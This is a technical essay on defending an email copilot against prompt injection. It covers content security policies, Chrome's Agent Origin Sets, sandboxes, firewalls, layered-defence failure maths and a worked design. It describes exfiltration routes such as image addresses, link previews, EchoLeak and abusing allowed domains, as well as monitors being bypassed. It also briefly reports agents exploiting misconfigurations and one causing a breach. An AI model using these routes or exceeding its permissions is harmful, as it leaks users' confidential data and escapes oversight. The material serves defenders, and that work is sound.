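OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect the browser to another site, and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Parker describes a comparable rule in Chrome that limits addresses written by the model to known public ones.

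A public address is unlikely to contain the employee's data, but the page it leads to may contain another injection. OpenAI claims to prevent only quiet leaks through the address itself. The choice between several public addresses could also reveal a little information, as a yes-or-no answer can. A link to a file on the company's own SharePoint site would probably trigger a warning, because a public crawler should not have found it.

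Other programs may also display the copilot's text. Slack and Discord fetch posted links to show previews, so a copilot's message there could leak data without a click (Willison, 2024). Software that posts to Slack can turn the previews off. Willison (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and that data could leak when her mail program displayed them. An approval rule that exempts mail to oneself therefore relies on the mail program to block outside images.

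### Content security policies

A content security policy lists the servers from which a web page may load images, scripts and other material. The website sends the policy to the browser along with the page, and the browser enforces it, so an image that the copilot's own filter missed still cannot load from an unlisted server.

The browser checks a request's destination against a list of allowed servers, but not whether the address contains confidential data, such as a price. Data can therefore leave through an allowed server that forwards requests. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, in which data could leave through an allowed service.

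*Connection Allowlists*, by West, who edits the content security policy standard, identifies other weaknesses in that standard. The standard has separate rules for different kinds of content, although a leak through a font is as bad as one through an image. It also doesn't cover some connections, such as looking up a server's network address in advance.

West's draft proposes that the browser check all of a page's network connections against a single list of allowed destinations, including when the user moves to another page. Google's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) announced tests of the feature in April, and Google's *FedCM* (2026) reported in August that Chrome 152 was introducing it. Google warns that a strict list can break sign-in through another company's identity service. A copilot that cites websites would presumably face a similar problem, because its developers can't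 list every site a user might want to open.

The draft blocks all redirects, but West doubts this will satisfy developers. He also warns that the list applies to one page at a time, so an attacker who can run code on one page might use another page on the same site with a looser list. The list also does not cover messages between pages within the browser.

### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

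A browser policy does not restrict programs the copilot runs outside the browser. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access its environment provides. It recommends running such code in isolated environments and allowing outgoing traffic only to approved destinations.

A sandbox limits what code can access, whereas an output filter checks the content of text. Suppose the copilot writes a script to chart delivery dates, and the script tries to upload the finance note in encoded form. A filter might not recognise the note, but a sandbox without network access would block the upload. If the copilot instead wrote the renewal price into the summary, the sandbox wouldn't prevent the disclosure, because displaying a summary doesn't require the script to access anything.

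Many tasks require some network access, for example to download a software package. The sandbox then needs an allow-list of permitted destinations, with all others blocked by default. The protection depends on who can add to the list and which connections it covers.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Parker describes Agent Origin Sets, a design that limits which websites Chrome's agent can use for a task. Browsers already separate sites by origin, the combination of protocol, server name and port, so a page from one origin normally can't read a page from another. But an agent that works across several sites could carry data between them, and the design is meant to limit this.

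For each session, Chrome keeps a set of read-only origins, whose content the agent can read, and a set of read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. Data from either set may go only to read-writable origins. If a page contains an embedded frame from an origin in neither set, such as an advertisement, Chrome does not send the frame's content to the model.

Suppose the employee asks the agent to copy the delivery date from a carrier's tracking page into the supplier's order portal. The agent would be able to read both sites but write only to the portal. An injection on the tracking page could not make the agent type the date into a third site, but it could still make the agent enter the wrong date in the portal.

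The planning model can propose a new site, but only a separate gating function can add it. For a new page, a variant of the User Alignment Critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The same check applies if a page redirects to another origin. The employee can share an open page with the agent, but this does not let the planning model add further sites.

The gating function does not receive untrusted web content, which protects it from direct injection. But the critic is a model, so its judgement of relevance can be wrong, and the browser enforces mistaken entries as reliably as correct ones. Agent Origin Sets are therefore partly deterministic and partly probabilistic.

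Chrome's first version, announced in December 2025, tracked only the read-writable set, so it restricted where the agent could act but not yet everything it could read. Berschadski wrote in August 2026 that Chrome limits agents to relevant origins, but did not mention the two sets.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in early 2026. In several, the separation between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. They demonstrated a complete data theft only on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, but Chrome with Gemini also met the preconditions for one. The missing read-only set may be part of the reason, since the design relies on it to hide content from unrelated sites.

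### GitHub Copilot's firewall

GitHub Copilot's cloud agent works on programming tasks in an environment hosted by GitHub. GitHub limits the agent's internet access with a firewall that is on by default. The agent can always reach the GitHub servers it needs, and a recommended allow-list adds common sources of software packages and operating-system updates.

An administrator can allow a domain and all its subdomains, or a narrower web address, which covers only that protocol, server and path, along with anything below the path. A company could therefore allow one project's folder on its package server without allowing the others.

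The agent has no part in approving these additions. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that organisation administrators can set the rules for all repositories, which hold each project's code. By default, each repository's administrators can still add destinations or switch the firewall off. A company that wants a uniform list has to change these defaults.

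When the firewall blocks a request, the agent's proposed code changes include a warning with the address and the command that made the request. The warning can help the programmer notice a prompt injection or an address missing from the allowlist.

According to GitHub, the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover programs that run during environment setup or tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. It applies only inside GitHub's hosted environment, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

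The table shows how other coding agents differ. It draws on GitHub's documentation, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and OpenAI's *Agent internet access*.

| Agent | Network access at the start | Who can extend it | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's servers and the recommended list | Organisation and repository administrators | MCP servers and setup steps |
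| Claude Code with its command sandbox on | No domains; the user gets a prompt for each new one | The user, unless the company restricts the list | Built-in file tools, MCP servers and excluded commands |
| Codex cloud, OpenAI's coding agent | None during the agent's work | Whoever configures the environment | Setup scripts, which have full internet access |

In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits on every command and any program the command starts. By default, commands can still read almost the whole computer, including files with passwords and keys, which makes the network restrictions more important. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code fails open, meaning it displays a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.

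A command that fails inside the sandbox may run outside it if the user approves. Administrators can disable this option, but they can't stop developers from adding commands to the sandbox's exclusion list.

### When outsiders can use an approved destination

Suppose a programmer at the manufacturer allows a coding copilot to reach github.com because the company keeps its code there. Anyone can publish a repository on GitHub, and an upload to a stranger's public repository goes to the same domain as an upload to the company's private one. A list of allowed domains therefore cannot block one without blocking the other.

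Outsiders can also post text on GitHub that the copilot may read. A single entry on the list can therefore expose the copilot to an injection and provide a route for sending data out. If the copilot can also read private code, it has all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Anthropic names github.com as an example of a domain that is too broad. OpenAI's optional preset for Codex includes github.com among about 70 domains, several of which host material from the public. If a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, a rule that includes subdomains can create the same problem by permitting every customer's server.

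A rule for a specific path could allow only the company's repositories. However, most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy that handles all connections from Claude Code's sandbox receives only the server's name, not the path. Anthropic warns that code may even be able to reach unlisted servers, because the proxy relies on the name the code supplies. A company can install its own proxy to decrypt traffic and check the full address, but that proxy has access to everything the copilot sends over those connections.

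OpenAI lets customers restrict Codex to requests meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, including legitimate ones, but a read request can still send data to the server in its address.

Removing the need for a public destination is often better. The company could keep approved software packages on an internal server and let the agent connect only to that server. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI has the agent fetch web pages from OpenAI's cache so that it doesn't have to contact the sites themselves. OpenAI also requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

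If the copilot must write to GitHub, the company can give it a credential for a single repository. But the code could use somebody else's credential, so the proxy would still have to check where on GitHub the data is going. Rules based on confidentiality labels could also check whether private data may go there.

### The reply to the supplier

The manufacturer's mail server is also an approved destination that outsiders can use, so a network allow-list would treat a message to the supplier the same as one to the stranger. Agent Origin Sets would have the same problem if Chrome's agent used the company's webmail, because the webmail site would have to be read-writable. The system can distinguish the two messages only by checking the recipient.

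A recipient check would let the copilot send the renewal price in a reply to the supplier, and a sandbox would not help because the copilot can write the message without running code. Of these controls, only data loss prevention could catch the price, and it could miss a paraphrase.

Displaying a draft reply can leak data before the employee approves it. If the draft contains an image whose address includes the price, her mail program could reveal the price by requesting the image in step 7. The display should therefore block outside images in drafts as well as in summaries. If a reply only gives a delivery date, the copilot could also send it as plain text, which cannot load an image. The employee would still need to check any web address in the text, because the supplier's mail program might turn it into a link.

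## Combining the layers into one design

No single defence can stop every leak of the renewal price. Developers therefore combine several, so that one may catch what another misses. Security engineers call this defence in depth.

### The argument for several layers

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Every layer fails sometimes.
2. The layers fail independently, which means that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next.
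3. An attack therefore rarely gets past all of them.

Every layer fails sometimes. Classifiers miss attacks, people approve dangerous commands, and even a fixed rule can fail, as when Copilot Chat summarised mail that customers' rules should have excluded. It is much less certain that the layers fail independently, and the conclusion depends on that premise.

Suppose an injection classifier misses 10 per cent of attacks, a model that judges tool calls misses 20 per cent, and a content filter on outgoing mail misses 5 per cent. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

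0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. Now suppose that 4 per cent of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason, for example because they are in a language that none of the developers tested. Each layer still misses 10, 20 or 5 per cent overall, so separate tests would give the same results as before. Among the other 96 per cent of attacks, the layers miss about 6.25, 16.7 and 1.04 per cent. The share that gets past all three is then

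0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 × 0.167 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.0401,

or about 40 in 1,000. Together, the layers can never miss more than the best of them misses alone, which here is 5 per cent. The shared weakness has therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the other two.

If each message is an independent attempt, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success at the lower rate and a 98 per cent chance at the higher rate.

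A developer can use the same numbers to decide which layer to add next. A fourth layer that misses 10 per cent of attacks but has the same weakness as the existing layers leaves the overall miss rate at 4.0 per cent, while one that misses half of all attacks for unrelated reasons cuts it to 2.0 per cent.

Developers rarely publish how often defences fail together, but two experiments allow a rough check. In the LLMail-Inject contest, 60 per cent of teams eventually beat Prompt Shields at the hardest level, 53 per cent beat spotlighting, 44 per cent beat TaskTracker and 32 per cent beat the LLM judge. If these successes were independent, about 4.5 per cent of teams should have beaten all four combined, but 17 per cent did. Part of the gap may come from skill, since a team that beats one defence is probably good at beating others, but real attackers differ in skill too.

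In the other experiment, Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the paid testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automatic judge blocked (15 per cent), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5 per cent). People were worse at catching the commands that the judge had missed, perhaps because these looked most like ordinary work, so even a person and a model may not fail independently.

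### What the layers have in common

Marking, trained resistance and injection classifiers all work on the outsider's paragraph, so one unusual phrasing can defeat all three. They also assume a line between instructions and data, but David C argues that language models do not separate the two. The supplier's request to write to his colleague is both information and an instruction, so it causes the same problem for all three.

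Layers built from the same model family may have been trained on the same examples and have the same gaps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that several agents approve actions of moderate risk. If all the agents run on one model, their agreement may add little assurance.

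Fixed rules can also fail together. A data loss prevention rule and a flow check based on sensitivity labels both depend on the finance note being labeled. If the colleague in finance forgot to label it, both might let the price through. And if a bug makes the orchestrator skip its monitors, none of them can stop a leak, however many there are.

Layers are more likely to fail for different reasons if they examine different information, work by different mechanisms and are controlled by different people. A recipient check does not depend on the wording of the outsider's paragraph. The mail server's list of sent messages comes from a system the copilot cannot edit. Two injection classifiers from different companies are a weaker combination, because both take the paragraph as input.

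Attackers can also make the layers fail together by trying many versions of a message and keeping one that gets past every layer, even if the layers' faults are unrelated. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that could let data leave Microsoft 365 Copilot despite several layers of defence. Microsoft had fixed it before it was disclosed in June 2025. In 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered another data leak in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in August. Neither flaw is known to have been abused.

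Reports like these do not give a failure rate, because researchers stop once they find one route that works. They do show that the number of layers is a poor measure of safety. Natanzi and Tang conclude that current defences "rarely compose". In their example, a malicious document influences what the system retrieves, distorts the summary, triggers a tool call and then hides the evidence in a report. A test of one layer would cover only one of these stages.

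### Prevention, detection and limited impact

Microsoft sorts its defences into those that prevent an injection, those that detect it and those that limit its impact.

| Aim | Measures | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the injection | Hardened system prompts, spotlighting | How the model responds to instructions and marks |
| Detect the injection | Prompt Shields, with alerts in Defender | How a classifier scores the text |
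| Limit the impact | Permissions, sensitivity labels and data loss prevention rules | Ordinary code and correct settings |
| Limit the impact | Blocks on known ways of sending data out | Ordinary code |
| Limit the impact | The user's consent | A fixed gate and a person's attention |

The prevention and detection layers are all probabilistic and work on text the outsider wrote, so they are the layers most likely to fail together. Most of the limits on impact, by contrast, do not depend on recognising an injection. Microsoft asks for the user's consent only where it cannot sufficiently detect or limit an impact by other means, and accepts that asking makes the product less convenient.

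The scheme is ordered by the path of an attack, not by importance. Most of the deterministic defences, which Microsoft itself prefers, are under the last aim, so a company that worked through the scheme from the top might spend most of its effort on prompts and classifiers before it got to permissions.

### Where official guidance agrees and differs

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want overlapping layers, with controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. They call for least privilege, human approval for high-impact actions, and logs that the agent cannot write to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for the identity of AI agents in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST wants an agent's permissions not to depend on what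 it chooses to attempt, and considers that "guardrails alone are insufficient". To prevent confused deputy problems, it recommends combining delegated authority, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

The sources disagree mainly about filters. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wants designers to focus more on deterministic limits on what the system can do than on keeping malicious text from the model. He warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. The joint guidance, which his own organisation helped to write, recommends injection filters and a clear instruction hierarchy alongside permissions, without ranking them. Natanzi and Tang agree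 with David C, arguing that narrower privileges and fixed tool boundaries usually reduce risk more reliably than adding instructions to the prompt.

David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this would stop the outsider's paragraph completely. But after reading the supplier's question, the copilot would have only the supplier's privileges, so it could not open the note from logistics or send mail as the employee. It could handle the pump-parts request under this rule only if the part that reads outside mail were separate from the part that replies.

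The joint guidance is stricter than Microsoft about where companies should use such systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out a copilot that reads a confidential price and writes to the other side in the negotiation. The guidance mainly concerns systems that run without continuous human intervention, so a copilot that waits for approval is only partly covered. It is also not entirely consistent, since it later recommends controls for high-stakes actions.

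The agencies also want agents to stop by default and refer unclear cases to a person, whereas Copilot Studio's external check lets the agent continue unless an administrator changes the setting.

OWASP's list ranks risks, not defences, so it doesn't show which defence should come first. The agencies recommend OWASP's material for working out possible attacks, but note that its 2025 list focuses on weaknesses in language models and may miss some specific to agents.

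In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for incidents with highly capable agents, mainly during training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that their definition of a control incident covers only significant actions that nobody instructed. The definition would not apply if the outsider's paragraph led the copilot to send out the renewal price, because an attacker's instruction still counts, but it might apply if the model added the price by itself. The distinction could help an investigator, but the company would lose the same information in both cases, so a good design has to cover both.

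### A complete design for the pump-parts request

The design below handles the summary and the reply separately. The summary needs all four messages, including the finance note, but goes only to the employee. The reply goes outside the company but needs only one date. As in Willison's two-model design, a planning model handles the request without reading the mail, and a second model reads the mail but has no tools.

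The employee first selects the supplier's thread. Ordinary code then takes the recipient from that thread, accepting only the supplier's address on record and leaving out anyone else who was copied in. The reply is a fixed plain-text sentence with a blank for a date.

| Step | Deterministic limit | Probabilistic check | Behaviour on failure | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Sign-in; recipient comes from the thread she selects | None | No sign-in, no request; no thread, no reply | User, time, thread |
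| 2. Opening the context | Only mail search and reply-in-thread; approved tool descriptions; no memory from outside sources | None | Leave out any unapproved tool or unlabelled memory | Model version, tools, memory entries |
| 3. Search | Her permissions; one week's mail on the contract; read-only credential | None | Return nothing if permissions are unavailable | Query, message identifiers |
| 4. Messages return | Labels for origin and readers; text stays out of the planning model's context | Injection classifier on each message | Treat unlabelled text as untrusted and readable only by her; treat a missing score as a warning | Labels, scores |
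| 5. Model calls | Reading model has no tools; for the reply, it can return only a date | Marking and trained resistance | Ask her if the answer is not a date | Which messages went to which model |
| 6. Tool call | Recipient on record; fixed sentence; date must occur in a colleague's message | Second model compares the call with her request | Refuse if a rule fails; hold if the second model gives no answer | Full call, verdict, rule |
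| 7. Display and approval | No outside images; exact text and recipient shown; only her click approves | Her judgement | Do not send without approval; approval expires | Text shown, decision, time |
| 8. Sending | Message must match the approved fingerprint; credential works once | None | Refuse and ask for new approval | The mail server's own entry |

Fixed limits come first in planning because they determine what the other layers must catch. If the code sets the recipient, classifiers don't have to recognise every request to message a stranger. Suppose nine tenths of the attacks that get past all three layers in the earlier calculation try to send a message to an address other than the supplier's. The recipient rule would block all of them, and the share of attacks that get through would fall from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

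Rules also run before model-based checks at each step that has both. Comparing two addresses takes almost no time, and a second model doesn't need to assess a call that a rule already forbids. The employee comes last because her attention is the scarcest resource in the design. By the time she gets the draft, it has one recipient and one sentence, so she can check the date against the logistics note in a few seconds. Her approval also settles whether the supplier may have a date that logistics sent only to her, which no rule could decide.

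An unresponsive monitor delays sending but not reading. If the classifier does not respond in step 4, the copilot continues, because the reading model cannot act on what it reads. If the second model does not respond in step 6, the copilot holds the reply. The second model adds little in this narrow design. It can detect that the employee asked for a summary rather than a reply, but code already determines almost everything else.

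David C suggests that logs may need to include the model's full input and output, along with tool calls. That would put the finance note in the log too. The company could keep identifiers and verdicts in the general log and the full text in a separate store, with fewer readers and a shorter retention period. Natanzi and Tang also recommend logging the model version, policy decisions and approvals, which investigators would need to reconstruct how the copilot produced the reply.

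This design makes the copilot rigid. It cannot answer a question about packaging or cc the supplier's colleague. The employee can do either by editing the draft, but the edited message then needs a new approval. If the company let the model write the whole reply, the recipient rule would still hold, but only the content filter, the second model and the employee could keep the renewal price from reaching the supplier, and all of them can miss it.

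### If every model is misled

The hardest test of the design is to assume that every model in it does what an outside attacker wants. In that case, the classifier flags nothing, the reading model returns false answers, the planning model proposes the most harmful tool call available, and the second model approves it.

The renewal price still cannot reach the stranger by mail, because no model sets the recipient. It cannot appear in the reply to the supplier, because the reply can contain only a date. It cannot leave through an image in the summary, because the display does not load images. These limits hold even if the employee approves everything without reading it.

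A wrong date could still go out. The rule in step 6 accepts any date in a colleague's message, and the finance note might well mention the contract's renewal date. The rule would also accept a date in an outsider's text that a colleague had forwarded. In both cases, the employee is the last person who could catch the error.

Nothing in this design guarantees that the summary is true. A misled reading model could tell her that finance wants her to send the renewal price to a certain address, and she might send it herself. The copilot's monitors would not check that message, because she would write it in her ordinary mail program. The display can reduce this risk by listing the four messages and their senders next to the summary, so that she could at least notice that the request did not come from finance. Ordinary code should produce the list, since a model could leave out the outsider's message.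 If the company uses data loss prevention on staff mail, that might also catch the price.

Deterministic limits also depend on the code that implements them. They work only if the mail tool rejects calls from anything but the orchestrator, the orchestrator runs every check, and the supplier's record contains the correct address.

### A read-only copilot and one that runs code

A copilot that only summarises mail still needs the permission filter on the search, the labels that keep excluded material out, the display without outside images, and a record of which messages it used. It doesn't need the recipient rule, fixed sentence, approval or fingerprint, so steps 6 and 8 can be dropped. For assistants over private documents, Natanzi and Tang would start with access control before retrieval, provenance labels, isolation of untrusted context, and logging. They do not include an injection classifier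 among these first measures.

A "read-only" copilot must also have no indirect way to send data out. If it can search the web, its queries leave the company, and a misled model could include the renewal price in them. Developers would have to remove web search or run it in a session that has never received the mail. Links can also carry data out, so they need similar restrictions. With those routes closed, the main remaining danger is a false summary.

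Running code safely requires several layers. Suppose the employee also asks for a chart of delivery dates, and the copilot writes a script to draw it. The script should run in a sandbox that contains only the dates, with no access to the mail, the credentials or a network. If the script needs a software package, the sandbox should connect through a gateway that allows access only to the company's package server.

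The practices from NIST and the two security agencies apply well here, although they are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. According to the National Law Review, they include single-use infrastructure, strict lists of network destinations behind a monitored gateway, and a way to stop an agent quickly. Under these practices, operators also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. If the company destroys the machine after each task, it also removes scheduled jobs and background processes, which in the guardscope analysis bypassed every monitor placement above the operating system's kernel. While the machine exists, a monitor in the kernel can watch what the script does.

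The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that agents should have no write access to logs, that a person should review any request to delete logs, and that operators should be able to return the system to an earlier version. For a programming copilot, Natanzi and Tang suggest sandboxing the agent, restricting its file access and requiring approval before it commits changes. Approval matters because the code may run again later on a company server with real credentials, where the original sandbox no longer limits it. A programmer should therefore review the change before it leaves the sandbox, and the company should test it in an environment without secrets.

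### Testing the parts and the whole

To test a fixed limit, a tester replaces the model with a small program that proposes forbidden calls, such as a message to the stranger, a hidden recipient, a sentence where the date should be, or text changed after approval. Each call should fail every time. The test takes little effort, gives the same result on every run, and directly checks whether the limit holds under the assumption that every model is misled. It should also cover faults, such as a classifier that does not respond or a message without a label.

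Each probabilistic layer needs a measured miss rate and false-alarm rate, preferably on mail like the company's own. But separate rates cannot reveal a shared weakness, as the calculation with three layers showed. Testers can measure joint failures by having every layer score every attack, even those an earlier layer would have blocked. They then compare the share of attacks that every layer missed with the product of the individual miss rates.

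If the joint failure rate were 4 per cent, 100 attacks would have a 98 per cent chance of revealing at least one joint failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a joint failure. Both figures assume that the attacks are independent samples of what real attackers would send, so 3,000 variations on one template would provide much weaker evidence.

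A test of the whole system runs from the employee's request to what leaves the company. Natanzi and Tang distinguish measures of the model, such as the share of attacks that change its output, from measures of the system, such as unauthorised actions, unauthorised access to data, time to detection and successful recovery. In the pump-parts request, an injection that changed the model's proposed call but produced no outside message would count as a successful attack on the model measures and a failed one on the system measures. Both results are useful because the layer that stopped this attack may not stop the next.

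The test should also include harmless requests, because a copilot that never sends anything would pass every test for leaks. Testers could measure how many replies to suppliers it completes, how often it asks for approval, and how it handles the request to write to the supplier's colleague.

People who know the design should also try to break it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend regularly trying to bypass filters, monitors and human approval, and testing the system with different tools and levels of autonomy. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls may be the earliest sign of an attack. A whole-system exercise can test whether the security team notices those failures before an attack succeeds.

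Some faults arise from how components interact, even when each one works correctly. To find these, the agencies suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that examines when a command becomes unsafe in context. An analyst studying the command to send the reply might list cases that testing the classifier or the mail tool alone would miss, such as logistics changing the date after the employee approved it, or the supplier's record still listing the address of someone who has left.

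Test results go out of date because a new model or system prompt can change behaviour even when the rest of the code stays the same. Natanzi and Tang therefore advise keeping security tests under version control. The agencies also recommend extending a system's autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. The manufacturer might first have the copilot write summaries, then have it write drafts that the employee sends herself, and later let it send drafts she has approved.

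### What the vendor and the customer each answer for

A company that builds its own copilot can implement everything in the table. One that buys a finished product depends on the vendor for most of it, because it cannot split the vendor's model in two or change how the display handles images. The joint guidance reflects this by addressing its design advice mainly to developers, and its advice on deployment and operation to vendors and the organisations that run the systems.

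| Layer | Vendor's part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Model resistance and marking | Trains or chooses the model, marks untrusted text | Tests the product from outside |
| Permissions | Applies them in every search | Removes old sharing |
| Labels and data loss prevention | Enforces the rules | Writes the rules, labels the data |
| External monitor | Sends it enough information and obeys its verdict | Chooses it, sets what happens when it fails |
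| Display | Blocks images and unsafe links | Reports what gets through |
| Approval | Shows exactly what will go out | Decides which actions need it, trains staff |
| Records | Keeps model inputs, outputs and tool calls | Keeps sign-in and mail server logs |

Several layers depend on both the customer and the vendor, which makes it easy for each to rely on the other. In the Copilot Chat failure of early 2026, customers were responsible for having a suitable data loss prevention rule and Microsoft for enforcing it, but outside Microsoft, only a customer who tested the rule could have noticed the failure. The contract should therefore give the customer the right to test, notice of model changes and access to records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want the organisation to name who owns the risk and who is accountable for errors, so that employees do not become responsible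 by default because they clicked "approve".

The records are divided in a similar way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga points out that the vendor of a hosted agent holds the record of the agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of its own identity service and applications. He recommends treating the agent's account of its actions as a claim and checking it against the log of the system that received them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is consistent with the case for an independent record.

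Customers also need to keep their logs long enough to investigate faults that vendors report late. According to the same article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents caused a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Those incidents arose in training or evaluation, not in a customer's copilot. But if a copilot vendor took four months to report a fault and the manufacturer kept its logs for 180 days, it would have only about two months to search the relevant records before they were deleted.
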